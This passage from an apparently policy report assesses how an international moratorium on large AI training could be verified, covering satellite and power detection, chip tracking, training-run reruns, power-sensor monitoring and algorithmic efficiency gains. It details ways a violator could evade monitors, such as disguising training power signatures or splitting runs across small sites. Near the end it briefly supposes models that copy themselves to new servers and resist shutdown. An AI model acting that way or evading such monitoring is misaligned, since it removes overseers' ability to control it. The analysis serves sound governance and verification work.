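Satellite searches rely mostly on spotting cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 MW and turns nearly all of it into heat. The chips fit into a building of about 2,000 square meters, but they need a row of large cooling towers or a big chiller plant next to it. In the United States, only 3 percent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a small building with a row of them stands out.

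The kind of chiller that hospitals, hotels and supermarkets use can cool a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents. A hundred H100-equivalents fit into a 12-meter container with ordinary air-conditioning units. Koopmanschap and Barten write that nothing visible from outside distinguishes a site that small.

The evidence for drawing the line at 10 MW is thin. It comes from a single piece of open research, a program that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to recognize data centers in satellite images. In Koopmanschap and Barten's account, the program recognized every data center above 10 MW in the available sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. The paper does not say how many larger sites the program recognized or how often it mistook another building for a data center. If it wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, a nationwide search covering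 five million commercial buildings would produce 5,000 false alarms to check.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure rests on one study. They take the study as proof that detection is possible at 10 MW, and think that more effort or the methods of intelligence agencies might find smaller sites. Scher and colleagues give roughly similar limits. They expect clusters of 10,000 chips to be relatively easy to find, are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100.

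Electricity records have similar limits. A data center draws a lot of power day and night, while most commercial buildings use less at night. A utility would notice a steady 10 MW load, but many other customers have one, including cryptocurrency mines, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospitals. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. A 0.1 MW cluster would be one of millions of mid-sized customers in the United States alone. Inspectors also need the utility's cooperation, which a cheating state is unlikely to allow.

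Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than satellites, but a state can refuse to let them fly over its territory. Sensors that pick up vibration or noise have to be close to a building, so they can help confirm a suspicion but can't be used to search a whole country.

Better chips will also make any fixed limit in megawatts less useful, because satellite images show power and cooling equipment, while a cap applies to computation. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, a catalog entry updated in September 2026, estimates that a Google site in Nebraska has 199,000 H100-equivalents running on 237 MW. For 2028, it projects 904,000 on 395 MW. Calculated from those figures, H100-equivalents per megawatt would rise from about 840 to about 2,300. At the higher figure, 10,000 H100-equivalents would need only 4.4 MW, and Clymer's program missed every site in its sample below 10 MW.

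### The number of places to check

A search for smaller clusters has to consider far more sites. Pilz and Heim (2023), in *Compute at Scale*, estimated that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW, of which 110 to 225 were above 100 MW. They estimated that 10,000 to 30,000 were above 0.1 MW, which is enough for roughly a hundred H100s. They gave each range a 70 percent chance of containing the true number.

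For the largest sites, Pilz and Heim added up what the big technology companies had reported and compared the result with the industry's total power use. Small sites were harder to count because companies that run data centers for themselves publish little about them. Pilz and Heim also compared their estimated range with commercial lists of data centers that rent out space. They assumed that these make up 40 percent of all data centers, so one list implied a worldwide total of about 5,500 and another about 21,000. They expected their own estimates to miss a significant number of sites, especially small company-owned ones and sites in China.

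A more recent count by the market research firm 451 Research falls within the range. By early 2026 the firm had listed more than 13,000 facilities in 130 countries, although its count includes cryptocurrency mines and may use a different definition of a data center. The number of data centers above 10 MW has probably grown since 2023 as companies built for AI.

Few of these places contain many AI chips, because most data centers run ordinary services such as websites, banking and storage. Pilz and Heim note that AI clusters sit in similar buildings and servers, so it is hard to tell them apart without knowing what hardware is inside. Someone has to go in and look, or the owner has to produce convincing records.

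The size of the search therefore depends heavily on the cap. At the highest cap, 10²⁷ FLOP, a 90-day run needs well over 100 MW. On the 2023 figures, that leaves at most a couple of hundred sites to check, most of them publicly known. At 10²⁴ FLOP, a violator needs so few chips that inspectors would have to consider tens of thousands of data centers as well as ordinary commercial buildings.

### When the owner is hiding the site

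All these limits assume that the owner isn't trying to avoid detection. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if owners try to conceal their chips, nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They think a site at the upper end would be difficult to hide, but they treat the question as very uncertain because public research can't show what intelligence agencies can find.

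A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could do about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, several times what the leading models of early 2025 took to train, and about 32,000 H100s could reach Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ in the same time (arithmetic). Reaching 10²⁶ in a year would take 3,200, a cluster too small for satellites to find reliably even when nobody is hiding it.

A cluster just large enough to break the cap of 10²⁴ would be a less urgent problem. The violator would probably train a weaker model than those anyone can download, unless better algorithms had made training more efficient. So the number of small clusters a moratorium can safely miss depends on whether research into those algorithms has stopped.

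Scher and colleagues think that states probably don't run large secret AI facilities yet. They expect that to change as governments come to see AI as strategically important, which is one reason they give for starting early.

### Informants, intelligence and inspections

When investigators can't tell from a building whether it holds chips, they have to rely on people and documents. Scher and colleagues expect whistleblowers to be very useful to foreign verifiers at every cluster size, but only somewhat useful to a government searching at home. Even a secret state project needs many staff, and some of them may fear what they are building.

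The agreement would protect informants and their relatives from retaliation, cancel any confidentiality contract that barred them from reporting, and have states offer them asylum. The drafters consider cash rewards but leave them out because governments might see the rewards as paying citizens to betray their country. These protections go further than the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which doesn't protect informants from their own governments. They would still be hard to use in a country where contacting a foreign agency is dangerous. Koopmanschap and Barten add that smaller sites have fewer potential informants because they employ fewer people.

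The technical body would have no intelligence service of its own. States would continue to use satellites, intercepted communications and human sources, and would choose what to pass on. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly used intelligence from its members when it investigated undeclared enrichment in Iran, and such intelligence also led it to demand a special inspection in North Korea. Each state would promise not to interfere with the others' methods or deliberately conceal things from them, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the 1972 treaty on missile defenses. The United States and China would each run a separate verification effort and receive everything the technical body knows.

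Any party could follow up a suspicion by requesting a challenge inspection. Once the council had agreed, the host would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. In the meantime, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. No country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

The voting rule has a serious weakness. Because the council decides by consensus, the United States or China could block an inspection on its own soil. The inspected state also has to approve the individual inspectors. A refusal would look suspicious, but the agreement would give the other side no way to settle the suspicion.

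Twenty inspections a year are also far too few for a search. Pilz and Heim estimate that about a fifth of the world's data centers are in China. If that share holds for sites above 10 MW, China had about 70 to 270 of them in 2023, and visiting each once at twenty a year would take between three and thirteen years. Challenge inspections can confirm or clear a suspicious site, but inspectors must first learn of it from intelligence or an informant.

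### The dispute over three inspections or seven

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem when they tried to ban all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so some events would remain doubtful unless inspectors visited the site, but inspectors might also spy. Daley (2026) describes in *Proving the Negative* how, in early 1963, Nikita Khrushchev was offering three on-site inspections a year while Washington wanted seven. Daley stresses that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, not the results of technical calculations.

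Nuclear inspectors could tell from seismic waves when and roughly where something had happened, and then had to find out what it was. A hidden cluster may give off no such signal, so inspectors can't be sure which places to inspect.

Finding one hidden site proves a violation, but finding a building empty proves only that it was empty that day. The better a state's search, the more reassurance it gets from finding nothing. If a government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its rival has a secret site, and its search would find such a site nine times out of ten, then finding nothing lowers the chance to about 2 percent. If the search would succeed only one time in ten, the chance falls only to about 18 percent. A search for a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents might well be close to the nine-in-ten case, while a search for a few hundred chips inside a military base would probably be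 closer to one in ten.

More access would improve the odds of finding hidden chips, but the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the openness a state needs to prove its compliance can also reveal weaknesses that a rival could exploit in a war. Daley applies their argument to a more modest agreement, in which the United States and China would only have to declare their large training runs and accept monitoring of them. Under a moratorium, each side would have more reason to cheat, and would presumably want more access to the other's military and commercial sites.

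The 1963 test ban treaty prohibited nuclear tests everywhere except underground, where checking would have required intrusive inspections and negotiators never agreed on how many to allow. Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent for starting with rules that states can verify. A moratorium based on the same principle would at first cover only clusters above about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A cluster just under that limit could do nearly 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days (our calculation), about as much as it took to train the leading models of early 2025.

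## Tracking new chips and checking what they run

Tracking each new chip from the factory onward would keep the stock of hidden chips from growing, and it looks practical because so few factories make AI chips. Governments would also have to check what the known chips are doing, because the hardware that runs a permitted chatbot could also train a forbidden model. The methods for checking use are much less mature. For now, checks would require inspectors inside the data centers, and researchers have tested the most promising sensors on only one chip at a time.

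### From the factory to certified destruction

An AI chip begins as circuits on a silicon wafer. Factories cut the wafer into dies, package each die with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, test the finished chip and mount it in a server. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to monitor every stage, including memory production. They would then follow each chip through sale and transport until it reaches a declared cluster.

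*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a chain of custody that starts at fabrication, because wafers and dies can go missing before they become finished chips, and because fewer companies can fabricate chips than can package them. The last holder would answer for any loss. Once a chip reached its final owner, the authorities would enter its unique number in a directory, which inspectors could check by asking owners to produce randomly chosen chips.

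Under the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, the technical body would normally approve sales of chips between member states. Sales of chipmaking machines would need the consent of the whole council, because a chip is useful for only a few years while a factory keeps producing for much longer. When a chip wears out, inspectors would supervise and certify its destruction by an approved method, and nobody could salvage or resell the parts without permission. Otherwise an owner could report working chips as scrap and move them to a hidden site.

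Arms inspectors have monitored factory gates before, under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. For thirteen years, the treaty allowed inspectors at former missile plants to weigh, and in some cases X-ray, any vehicle big enough to carry a missile. Chips are much easier to smuggle out, and it is hard to tell from the outside what a chip can do. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could still recognize today's AI chips by their large memory and specialized circuits for multiplying matrices, and leave alone smartphone chips from the same plants.

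They consider all this feasible because the supply chain is narrow. In 2025, TSMC made around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips. Most AI chips were made with versions of its five-nanometer process, which probably only two or three plants could run. Two or three companies dominated high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML made the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Shavit, using a looser standard, counted fewer than two dozen plants worldwide in 2023 that could make chips suitable for efficient AI training. China is building its own supply chain and already produces some notable AI chips, so inspectors would need access to both Chinese and Taiwanese plants.

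If inspectors can't track a plant's output, the plant has to stop making AI chips until the technical body accepts the tracking arrangements. Otherwise, the draft by Scher and colleagues lets production continue, although the council could limit annual output to lengthen breakout time. They also considered banning all new AI chips. Fewer chips would go missing under a ban, but the plants would still need monitoring, and the world would lose any benefits the chips might have brought.

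### Where a chip is

Someone could still move a registered chip from its declared site. Inspectors could guard against that immediately by counting chips and installing cameras, as Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. New chips might also report their own location. A server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it, and the server times the exchange. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within a thousandth of a second of the server sending its message, the chip must be less than 150 kilometers away. Using several servers in different places can narrow down the location.

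*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that chipmakers could automate these checks by updating the chips' firmware, the built-in software that controls them. In March 2026, in response to smuggling, the US House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed the Chip Security Act, which would make the Commerce Department require location checks on exported advanced chips.

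Scher and Thiergart worry most that someone could extract a chip's secret key and use it to send the chip's replies from somewhere else. An owner might also switch the mechanism off, so *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that new chips work only while they can prove their location. Even then, inspectors would know where a chip was but not what it was computing.

### Inspectors, cables and the off switch

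Training a model involves steps that ordinary use does not. To answer a question, the chips pass data forward through the model's weights. In training, they also repeatedly work backward from errors to find corrections, share the corrections with one another and update the weights. An inspector might find traces of these steps in the code, the traffic between machines or the electricity use.

Scher and colleagues let the technical body choose its methods. It could combine on-site staff, tamper-proof cameras, sensors for power, heat and network traffic, mechanisms on the chips, and reruns of work that operators have declared. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and verification studies, of which seven include on-site inspectors but only three include reruns.

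Other industries already have resident inspectors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two at every commercial nuclear power plant, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites around the world. An inspector in a data center can confirm that all the chips are there and that the cables match the plan, but these checks don't reveal what the chips are computing.

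Slowing the connections between groups of chips is a fairly simple way to limit their use. With 2025 methods, training requires chips to exchange far more data than answering questions does, so the chips could still run a chatbot, but large-scale training would be impractical. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and very slow links to everything else. They think this would take only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not need to see any code. However, 128 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP by themselves in about 90 days (arithmetic). Groups of that size might be acceptable under a higher cap, but the strictest cap would require smaller groups or a second check by inspectors.

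It is harder to tell whether an existing model is doing something dangerous, such as research that would help create superintelligence, because no new model is produced and the chips work much as they do for any other request. Scher and colleagues thought in August 2025 that existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much. They warned that monitoring would become harder, and might become impossible, the longer AI advanced before an agreement took effect.

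When the technical body can't get enough assurance about a group of chips, the operator has to switch them off, and inspectors must keep confirming that they stay off. This rule could apply widely at first, because Scher and colleagues expect that verification will probably require either continuous on-site monitoring or idle chips until better technology matures. As with challenge inspections, however, the United States or China could veto a finding that its own data centers must shut down.

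### Rerunning part of a declared training run

An inspector could check a developer's account of a training run without repeating the whole run. Shavit's method starts with the firmware on each chip, which briefly pauses the chip at random moments, about once every ten days in his example, and saves a copy of the weights held in its memory. The owner keeps this snapshot, and the firmware records only its hash, a short code that would change if the data did. Since the owner can't predict when the next snapshot will come, they can't swap in harmless weights just beforehand.

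Inspectors then examine a random sample of chips. Suppose an owner with 100,000 H100s secretly passes a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP and performs another 10²⁵ FLOP over the next 30 days. Only snapshots taken after the limit was passed count as evidence, since the owner might have stopped in time. The extra computation occupies about 3,800 chips, or 3.8 percent of the total, and after 30 days about 95 percent of those chips hold at least one such snapshot. A chip picked at random therefore has a 3.6 percent chance of carrying evidence. For a 90 percent chance of finding at least one chip that does, inspectors must examine n chips, where (1 − 0.036)ⁿ = 0.1, which is a little over 60 a month.

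Shavit calculated the yearly number of inspections for runs of different sizes:

| Limit on a training run | Inspections a year, owner with 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, owner with 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 60 | 6,020 |

Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the IAEA had in 2021, would be enough to catch training runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world. The estimate assumed 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and 1,000 inspections a year per inspector. Scaling it to 20 million chips and a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, while keeping the other assumptions, gives about 4,600 inspectors.

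A snapshot shows that a chip held certain numbers, but not where they came from. To show their origin, the developer supplies a transcript of the training run with the settings, the training data in order, and checkpoints, which are copies of all the weights saved at regular intervals. Inspectors choose pairs of neighboring checkpoints. For each pair, they load the earlier checkpoint, repeat the training steps in between and compare the result with the later one. Hardware noise makes the two differ slightly even when the transcript is accurate, so inspectors accept any result within a set distance of the later checkpoint.

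A hypothetical declared run of 10²³ FLOP might have 1,000 intervals between checkpoints. Rerunning 20 of them would take 2 percent of the original computation, which eight H100s could do in about three days. If the developer had made up a tenth of the intervals, the chance of missing every false one would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. Checking 44 intervals would reduce that chance to 1 percent. But if only one interval were false, a random sample of 20 would miss it 98 percent of the time. Inspectors therefore also need ways to spot suspicious intervals, and Shavit suggests that they keep some of these methods secret, as the IAEA does.

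A developer might also pass off one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last one ended. To prevent this, Shavit would require every run to start from random weights that inspectors can trace to a known generator. The developer might also have to submit a hash of the settings and data before training began.

Shavit presented the scheme as a set of open problems. Other researchers had already fooled earlier methods of checking training records, and a state could spend far more on doing so than they did. There was also no reliable way to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modeling, so some chips would have to be exempt from logging. Many older chips lack the security features the method needs.

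Some of the parts have improved since then. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a protocol for customers who pay a company to adapt a model they aren't allowed to inspect. The company divides the work into blocks and records hashes of the state at each boundary. The customer then reruns chosen blocks in a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a processor, and can check many blocks at once. But a government hiding a weapons program would be much harder to check than a company that wants to keep its customers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still lists cryptographic proof of training among the mechanisms that need research and development.

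### What sensors can tell

A sensor on the power supply gives inspectors information that the operator's software can't falsify. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the supply cables of one NVIDIA H200, a successor to the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings of the current while the chip trained or ran seventeen openly available models or did other kinds of work. A program that learned from these recordings could tell training, ordinary use and non-AI work apart with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were new to it. The main sign of training was a brief dip in power when the chip updated the weights.

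Gargiulo and Kulp tried to disguise training in four ways, and tested a detection program on each disguise after it had learned from the other three. The program caught at least 99 percent of the training under three of the disguises. Under the fourth it caught only 48 to 88 percent, but adding a rule that looks for the dip raised that to at least 98 percent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. At the upper end, the same run would take about three times as long, a delay that a patient state might accept.

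Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, reversed the method by teaching a program only what permitted work looks like and having it raise an alarm at anything else. Nobody had to guess how an operator might hide training. Kimpson hid 188 short bursts of training inside permitted work on an H200. The program detected them all, half of them within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. However, the GPU was idle for most of that time and spent less than half an hour on declared use of a model. The model was also tiny by frontier standards, with 168 million weights.

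This approach depends on the recordings of permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the alarm stayed on for 99.97 percent of the chip's idle time, so the inspector could at least see that something was wrong. But if the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors make the recordings, hidden training may later raise no alarm. Kimpson compares this to inspections of nuclear warheads, where inspectors must establish that a reference warhead is genuine before they check others against it. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recordings, repeat them over several days and test the monitor with training runs of their own. An alarm would show only that the chip did something its operator hadn't declared, and someone would then have to investigate whether it was a violation.

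Inspectors might also want to estimate how much computation took place from the electricity used. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) shows that a power reading alone limits the amount of hidden computation only weakly, because the energy per operation varies so much. On an NVIDIA A100, an older chip, a 16-bit operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 trillionths of a joule, depending mostly on the numbers involved. An 8-bit operation could add as little as 0.51. An inspector has to allow for declared 16-bit operations that use 2.19 trillionths of a joule each. If they use only 1.10, each one leaves enough spare energy for about two hidden 8-bit operations.

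Hidden work must also fit into the time that declared work leaves free. The largest amount that an inspector can't rule out, as a share of the machine's capacity, is therefore the smaller of two limits:

β = min[ s × h + b, (1 − h) × γ ]

Here h is the share of capacity that the declared work uses, and s is the number of hidden operations that the spare energy of one declared operation could power. The term b accounts for uncertainty about idle power. Calculated from the measurements, s is about 2.1 and b is about 0.26. The value of γ is 2 because the chip does 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. In the worst case the declared work uses 42 percent of capacity and both limits come to 1.16, so the inspector can't rule out that hidden work filled all the remaining time. This bound is deliberately pessimistic, but the researchers also constructed a schedule that would hide at least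 0.41.

Kimpson and colleagues get a much lower bound, 0.059 or about 6 percent of capacity, if inspectors can also rerun the declared work under known operating conditions and impose further restrictions. Whether that is low enough depends on the cap. If the figure carried over to a data center with 100,000 H100s, the hidden share could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in two days, enough for an entire forbidden run under the strict cap, but would need more than five years to reach 10²⁷ (own calculation).

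### When hardware could replace inspectors

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) groups verification methods into six layers. One is on the chip, and the others rely on devices outside it or on people, for instance through whistleblower programs. A state that defeated one layer would still face the others.

James Petrie and colleagues developed an ambitious design for the chip layer called the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. It puts a secure processor next to the AI chip to encrypt and authenticate the chip's data. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the processor could count FLOP, record which data went into training and prove that certain operations did not take place. If someone tried to break into it, it would erase its secrets, if necessary by permanently blowing fuses. The same survey covers systems in which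 several parties must each approve a training run cryptographically before it can start, and notes that no prototype exists.

Early estimates of how long such hardware would take have proved too optimistic. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart wrote that engineers could probably design and test one version of FlexHEG in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Most of the other methods they surveyed also needed years of research, although the two thought physical access could often make up for missing technology. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress. They expected it to take another two to five years to develop chips that could withstand a capable state that fears being caught, though weaker versions were possible within months. Adding the mechanisms to chips already in use might then take one or two more years, so remote monitoring would arrive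 between 2028 and 2032. In late 2026, Kimpson and colleagues wrote that tamper-resistant readings and trustworthy monitoring firmware still did not exist.

A moratorium adopted soon would therefore have to rely on people in data centers for its first several years. This would make it more intrusive than Aguirre's plan, in which the chips would do much of the enforcement.

### Trade secrets and military secrets

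The most serious practical objection to these inspections is that they could expose secrets. A company's code, data and model weights may be its most valuable property, and a military may use its chips for secret work. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the inspectors who approve training runs above 10²² FLOP would see the developer's code and data. The draft forbids inspectors to take data or storage devices away and requires their access to be supervised and logged, but these rules can't stop an inspector from remembering a training method.

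Shavit proposes letting inspectors check a training run without seeing its contents. The developer first hands over only hashes of the transcript. Later, it loads the code, data and weights into a trusted cluster, a small set of chips that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world. The cluster confirms that the material matches the hashes, reruns the chosen intervals, tests whether the run followed the rules, and releases only the result. For governments that don't want foreign inspectors in their data centers, Shavit suggests removing the storage from selected servers and shipping the chips to a neutral site for inspection.

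Rivals would have to agree on hardware that neither could have tampered with, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". To avoid part of that difficulty, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that captures a cluster's network traffic and keeps evidence for later checks. The proposal builds on network monitoring that Baker, Kulp and colleagues described and that Harack and colleagues, in Oxford, also explored. The gateway is still a schematic design, and it would not help find undeclared chips.

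How much inspectors must see depends on what the agreement forbids. They could check a plain limit on FLOP largely with hashes and reruns, but enforcing a ban on new training methods requires someone to recognize a new method. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that developers submit all the code they use for training on monitored clusters. Otherwise, a violator could develop a forbidden method on a small hidden cluster and then use it at scale in a monitored data center. Each research restriction that drafters add to the cap makes the secrecy problem worse.

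Using sensors is less intrusive than reading code, but sensors can also leak secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp note that attackers have used physical signals from chips to recover the structure and weights of AI models, and others have reconstructed users' text from the way a model divides its work internally. A government would want to know what a rival's probe recorded and where the recordings went.

States have accepted some exposure of this kind before. Under the START treaty, which took effect in 1994, the United States and Russia shared almost all the data their missiles transmitted during test flights. But missile tests are occasional, while a moratorium would require continuous monitoring of machines that companies and armed forces use every day.

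For sensitive sites, Scher and colleagues propose more automated equipment, less access for foreign inspectors and tighter security during visits. They admit this unequal treatment could make the agreement look unfair. The lighter checks would also apply at military and intelligence data centers, where a government could most easily run a secret project. If those checks were not convincing enough, the fallback rule would require switching off the chips, which a military that depends on them is unlikely to accept.

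## Why controlling chips is not enough: efficiency and research

A compute cap would weaken over time even if inspectors tracked every chip, because researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less computation. If that continues at the usual pace, a run that now needs a large data center will fit on a cluster too small to find within a few years. MIRI's proposal would therefore restrict research as well as chips, and enforcing that would mean monitoring scientists.

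### How fast algorithms improve

Algorithmic efficiency improves when someone finds better model designs, training methods or data. Scher and colleagues assume that the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third of its previous level each year, a figure Anson Ho and co-authors published in 2024. After about two years at that rate, a developer who obeyed a fixed cap of 10²⁴ FLOP could match what 10²⁵ FLOP achieves today, and after a little over four years, what 10²⁶ FLOP achieves today.

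Newer estimates are mostly higher and much less certain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year. In *The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, Peter Barnett of MIRI cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at about sixfold. They used 1,324 scores from 38 standard tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. To separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more computation, they looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family, the developer had trained models of different sizes with the same methods and data. On average, ten times the computation raised a model's score by 0.39 units. Among the most capable models, meanwhile, the score for a given amount of computation rose by about 0.30 units a year. A year of better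 algorithms was therefore worth about 0.77 of a tenfold increase in computation:

10^(0.30 ÷ 0.39) ≈ 6

The calculation depends heavily on the Llama figures, which come from only twelve models from one company. The two older families imply a fall of four- or fivefold a year, while Llama 3.1 implies twentyfold. Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but saw no strong reason to leave it out. Allowing for uncertainty, they give a range from no improvement to fiftyfold. When they followed the models with the most efficient algorithms instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to ninefold, with a range of three to forty.

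Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, still finds that published estimates differ by a factor of ten. Threefold a year looks like a cautious central figure, and sixfold is quite plausible.

These are averages over years, and a single discovery can bring a much larger gain. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the model design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, or around two years of ordinary progress at once. They worry more about such jumps than about steady improvement, which would give governments time to notice that the cap was failing.

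### From a data center to a single chip

The effect on enforcement can be worked out from the chip counts used earlier for a 90-day run, which were about 130,000 H100s for 10²⁷ FLOP and 130 for 10²⁴. If the computation needed falls by a factor g each year, the time until a run that now takes N chips takes only n is:

t = ln(N ÷ n) ÷ ln(g)

The table below gives the results in years, assuming that chips get no faster, that better algorithms help large and small runs equally, and that a violator has the best methods available.

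| Yearly fall in computation needed | From 130,000 chips to 10,000 | From 130 chips to 16 | From 130 chips to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 3.7 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| Threefold | 2.3 | 1.9 | 4.4 |
| Sixfold | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| Ninefold | 1.2 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Sixtyfold | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 |

A site with ten thousand chips is near the limit of satellite detection, and MIRI's agreement would leave clusters of up to sixteen chips unmonitored. If efficiency improves threefold a year, then after 2.3 years ten thousand chips could train a model that would break the highest proposed cap today. A sixteen-chip cluster could train a model at the strictest cap after 1.9 years, and a single chip could after 4.4. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, those times fall to 1.4, 1.2 and 2.7 years.

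Cheaper hardware adds to the problem. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computation each year. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, the cost of reaching a given capability would fall by a factor of 3.9 annually. At that rate, a run that costs $700,000 in rented chips today would cost about $780 in five years.

The figure for a single chip is the least reliable in the table, because efficiency gains may depend on the size of the training run. Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test this. If new methods help large runs more than small ones, the early drop from 130,000 chips would happen roughly on schedule, but the last steps down to one chip would take longer. The rates also come from a period when companies could test ideas on ever larger clusters. A cap would end that and probably slow progress somewhat, even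 without limits on research.

The table also doesn't show when a model becomes dangerous. Scher and colleagues chose 10²⁴ FLOP partly because they think it leaves a margin for better algorithms, so even if a single chip could train a model as capable as today's cap allows, that model might not be dangerous. A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP leaves much less margin.

Governments could respond by lowering the cap every year. If efficiency tripled annually, they would have to lower the cap from 10²⁴ to 10²² over about four years to keep capability constant. One or two H100s can do that much computation in 90 days. Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They are unsure whether anyone could monitor these computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

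### Training spread over many sites

A violator may not need all the chips in one place. Distributed training methods reduce the data that chips must exchange, so clusters in different places can train the same model over slower connections.

Eight sites with 16 H100s each could together reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 90 days, if splitting the work did not reduce efficiency (arithmetic). Reaching 10²⁷ in that time would take about 8,000 such sites, so splitting the work threatens the strict cap far more than the high one. MIRI's agreement would treat the eight sites as one illegal cluster because they work jointly on a task, but an inspector visiting any one of them would find a small cluster that looked legal.

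Barnett considers several responses in *The Closing Window*. A limit on the memory of unmonitored clusters, like the one in the agreement, might be enough. If it wasn't, governments could lower the permitted cluster size, though this would require a more intrusive search. Internet providers could also look for the data transfers that such training produces, although a competent state might disguise them. Intelligence agencies could also try to uncover the operation directly.

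Progress in distributed training would also undermine slow network cables as a safeguard, since they prevent training only as long as training needs fast links. Barnett notes that both leading AI companies and smaller groups are still publishing research on training over slower links.

### Models that are dangerous merely to run

Distributed training is one of fifteen developments that Barnett thinks could cause governments to lose the ability to restrain AI. He sorts them into failures to control hardware, the erosion of training caps, the creation of dangerous models, and political obstacles such as public dependence on AI and lobbying by AI companies. He also rates how easily governments could undo each one. Losing track of existing chips would be difficult to reverse, and continued algorithmic progress would be almost impossible to reverse because people can't be made to forget a published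 method. He gives the same rating to the development of a catastrophically dangerous model.

His definition of such a model covers any system that could cause a catastrophe itself, substantially help to build one that could, or be modified to do either. An AI that is very good at AI research might therefore qualify even if it never harms anyone directly.

Once such a model exists, a cap on training comes too late. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The weights of the largest openly published models take up about one terabyte, and 16 H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory, so a model of that size would fit on a cluster that MIRI's agreement leaves unmonitored. Enforcers would have to extend their search to much smaller clusters and either look for forbidden uses or ensure that the chips ran only approved models.

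Deleting the model would not solve this. Training leaves copies of the weights on many chips and in many saved checkpoints, and a developer could extract another copy even from secured hardware. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. A government that built a dangerous model and then destroyed it could not convince its rivals that it had done so. If thousands of people had already downloaded the weights, preventing the model's use could become effectively impossible.

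He also considers models that could obtain computing power, copy themselves to new servers and resist shutdown. Not all of them would be dangerous, but for those that were, he cites a RAND report that explores extreme measures such as shutting down the global internet or disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses. Even these measures might fail, since some data centers are shielded.

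Barnett knows of no reliable way for governments to tell that they are about to lose control, so he recommends acting early. The same uncertainty makes it hard to show that a halt is already necessary. He therefore proposes only preparations that he expects to be fairly cheap, such as tracking chips, encouraging small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning it, and requiring developers to report what their models can do. Those steps make sense even for a government that doubts it will ever want a moratorium. But they would not stop algorithms from improving. Barnett thinks that restraining AI for more than a few months would probably require some limits on research.

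### What the drafters would ban

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They support it here because AI advances through both computation and algorithms, so restricting only one would let progress continue through the other. They also fear that some approach other than today's deep learning could succeed with far less computation. They think much more efficient algorithms may remain undiscovered, since people learn from much less data than current models do.

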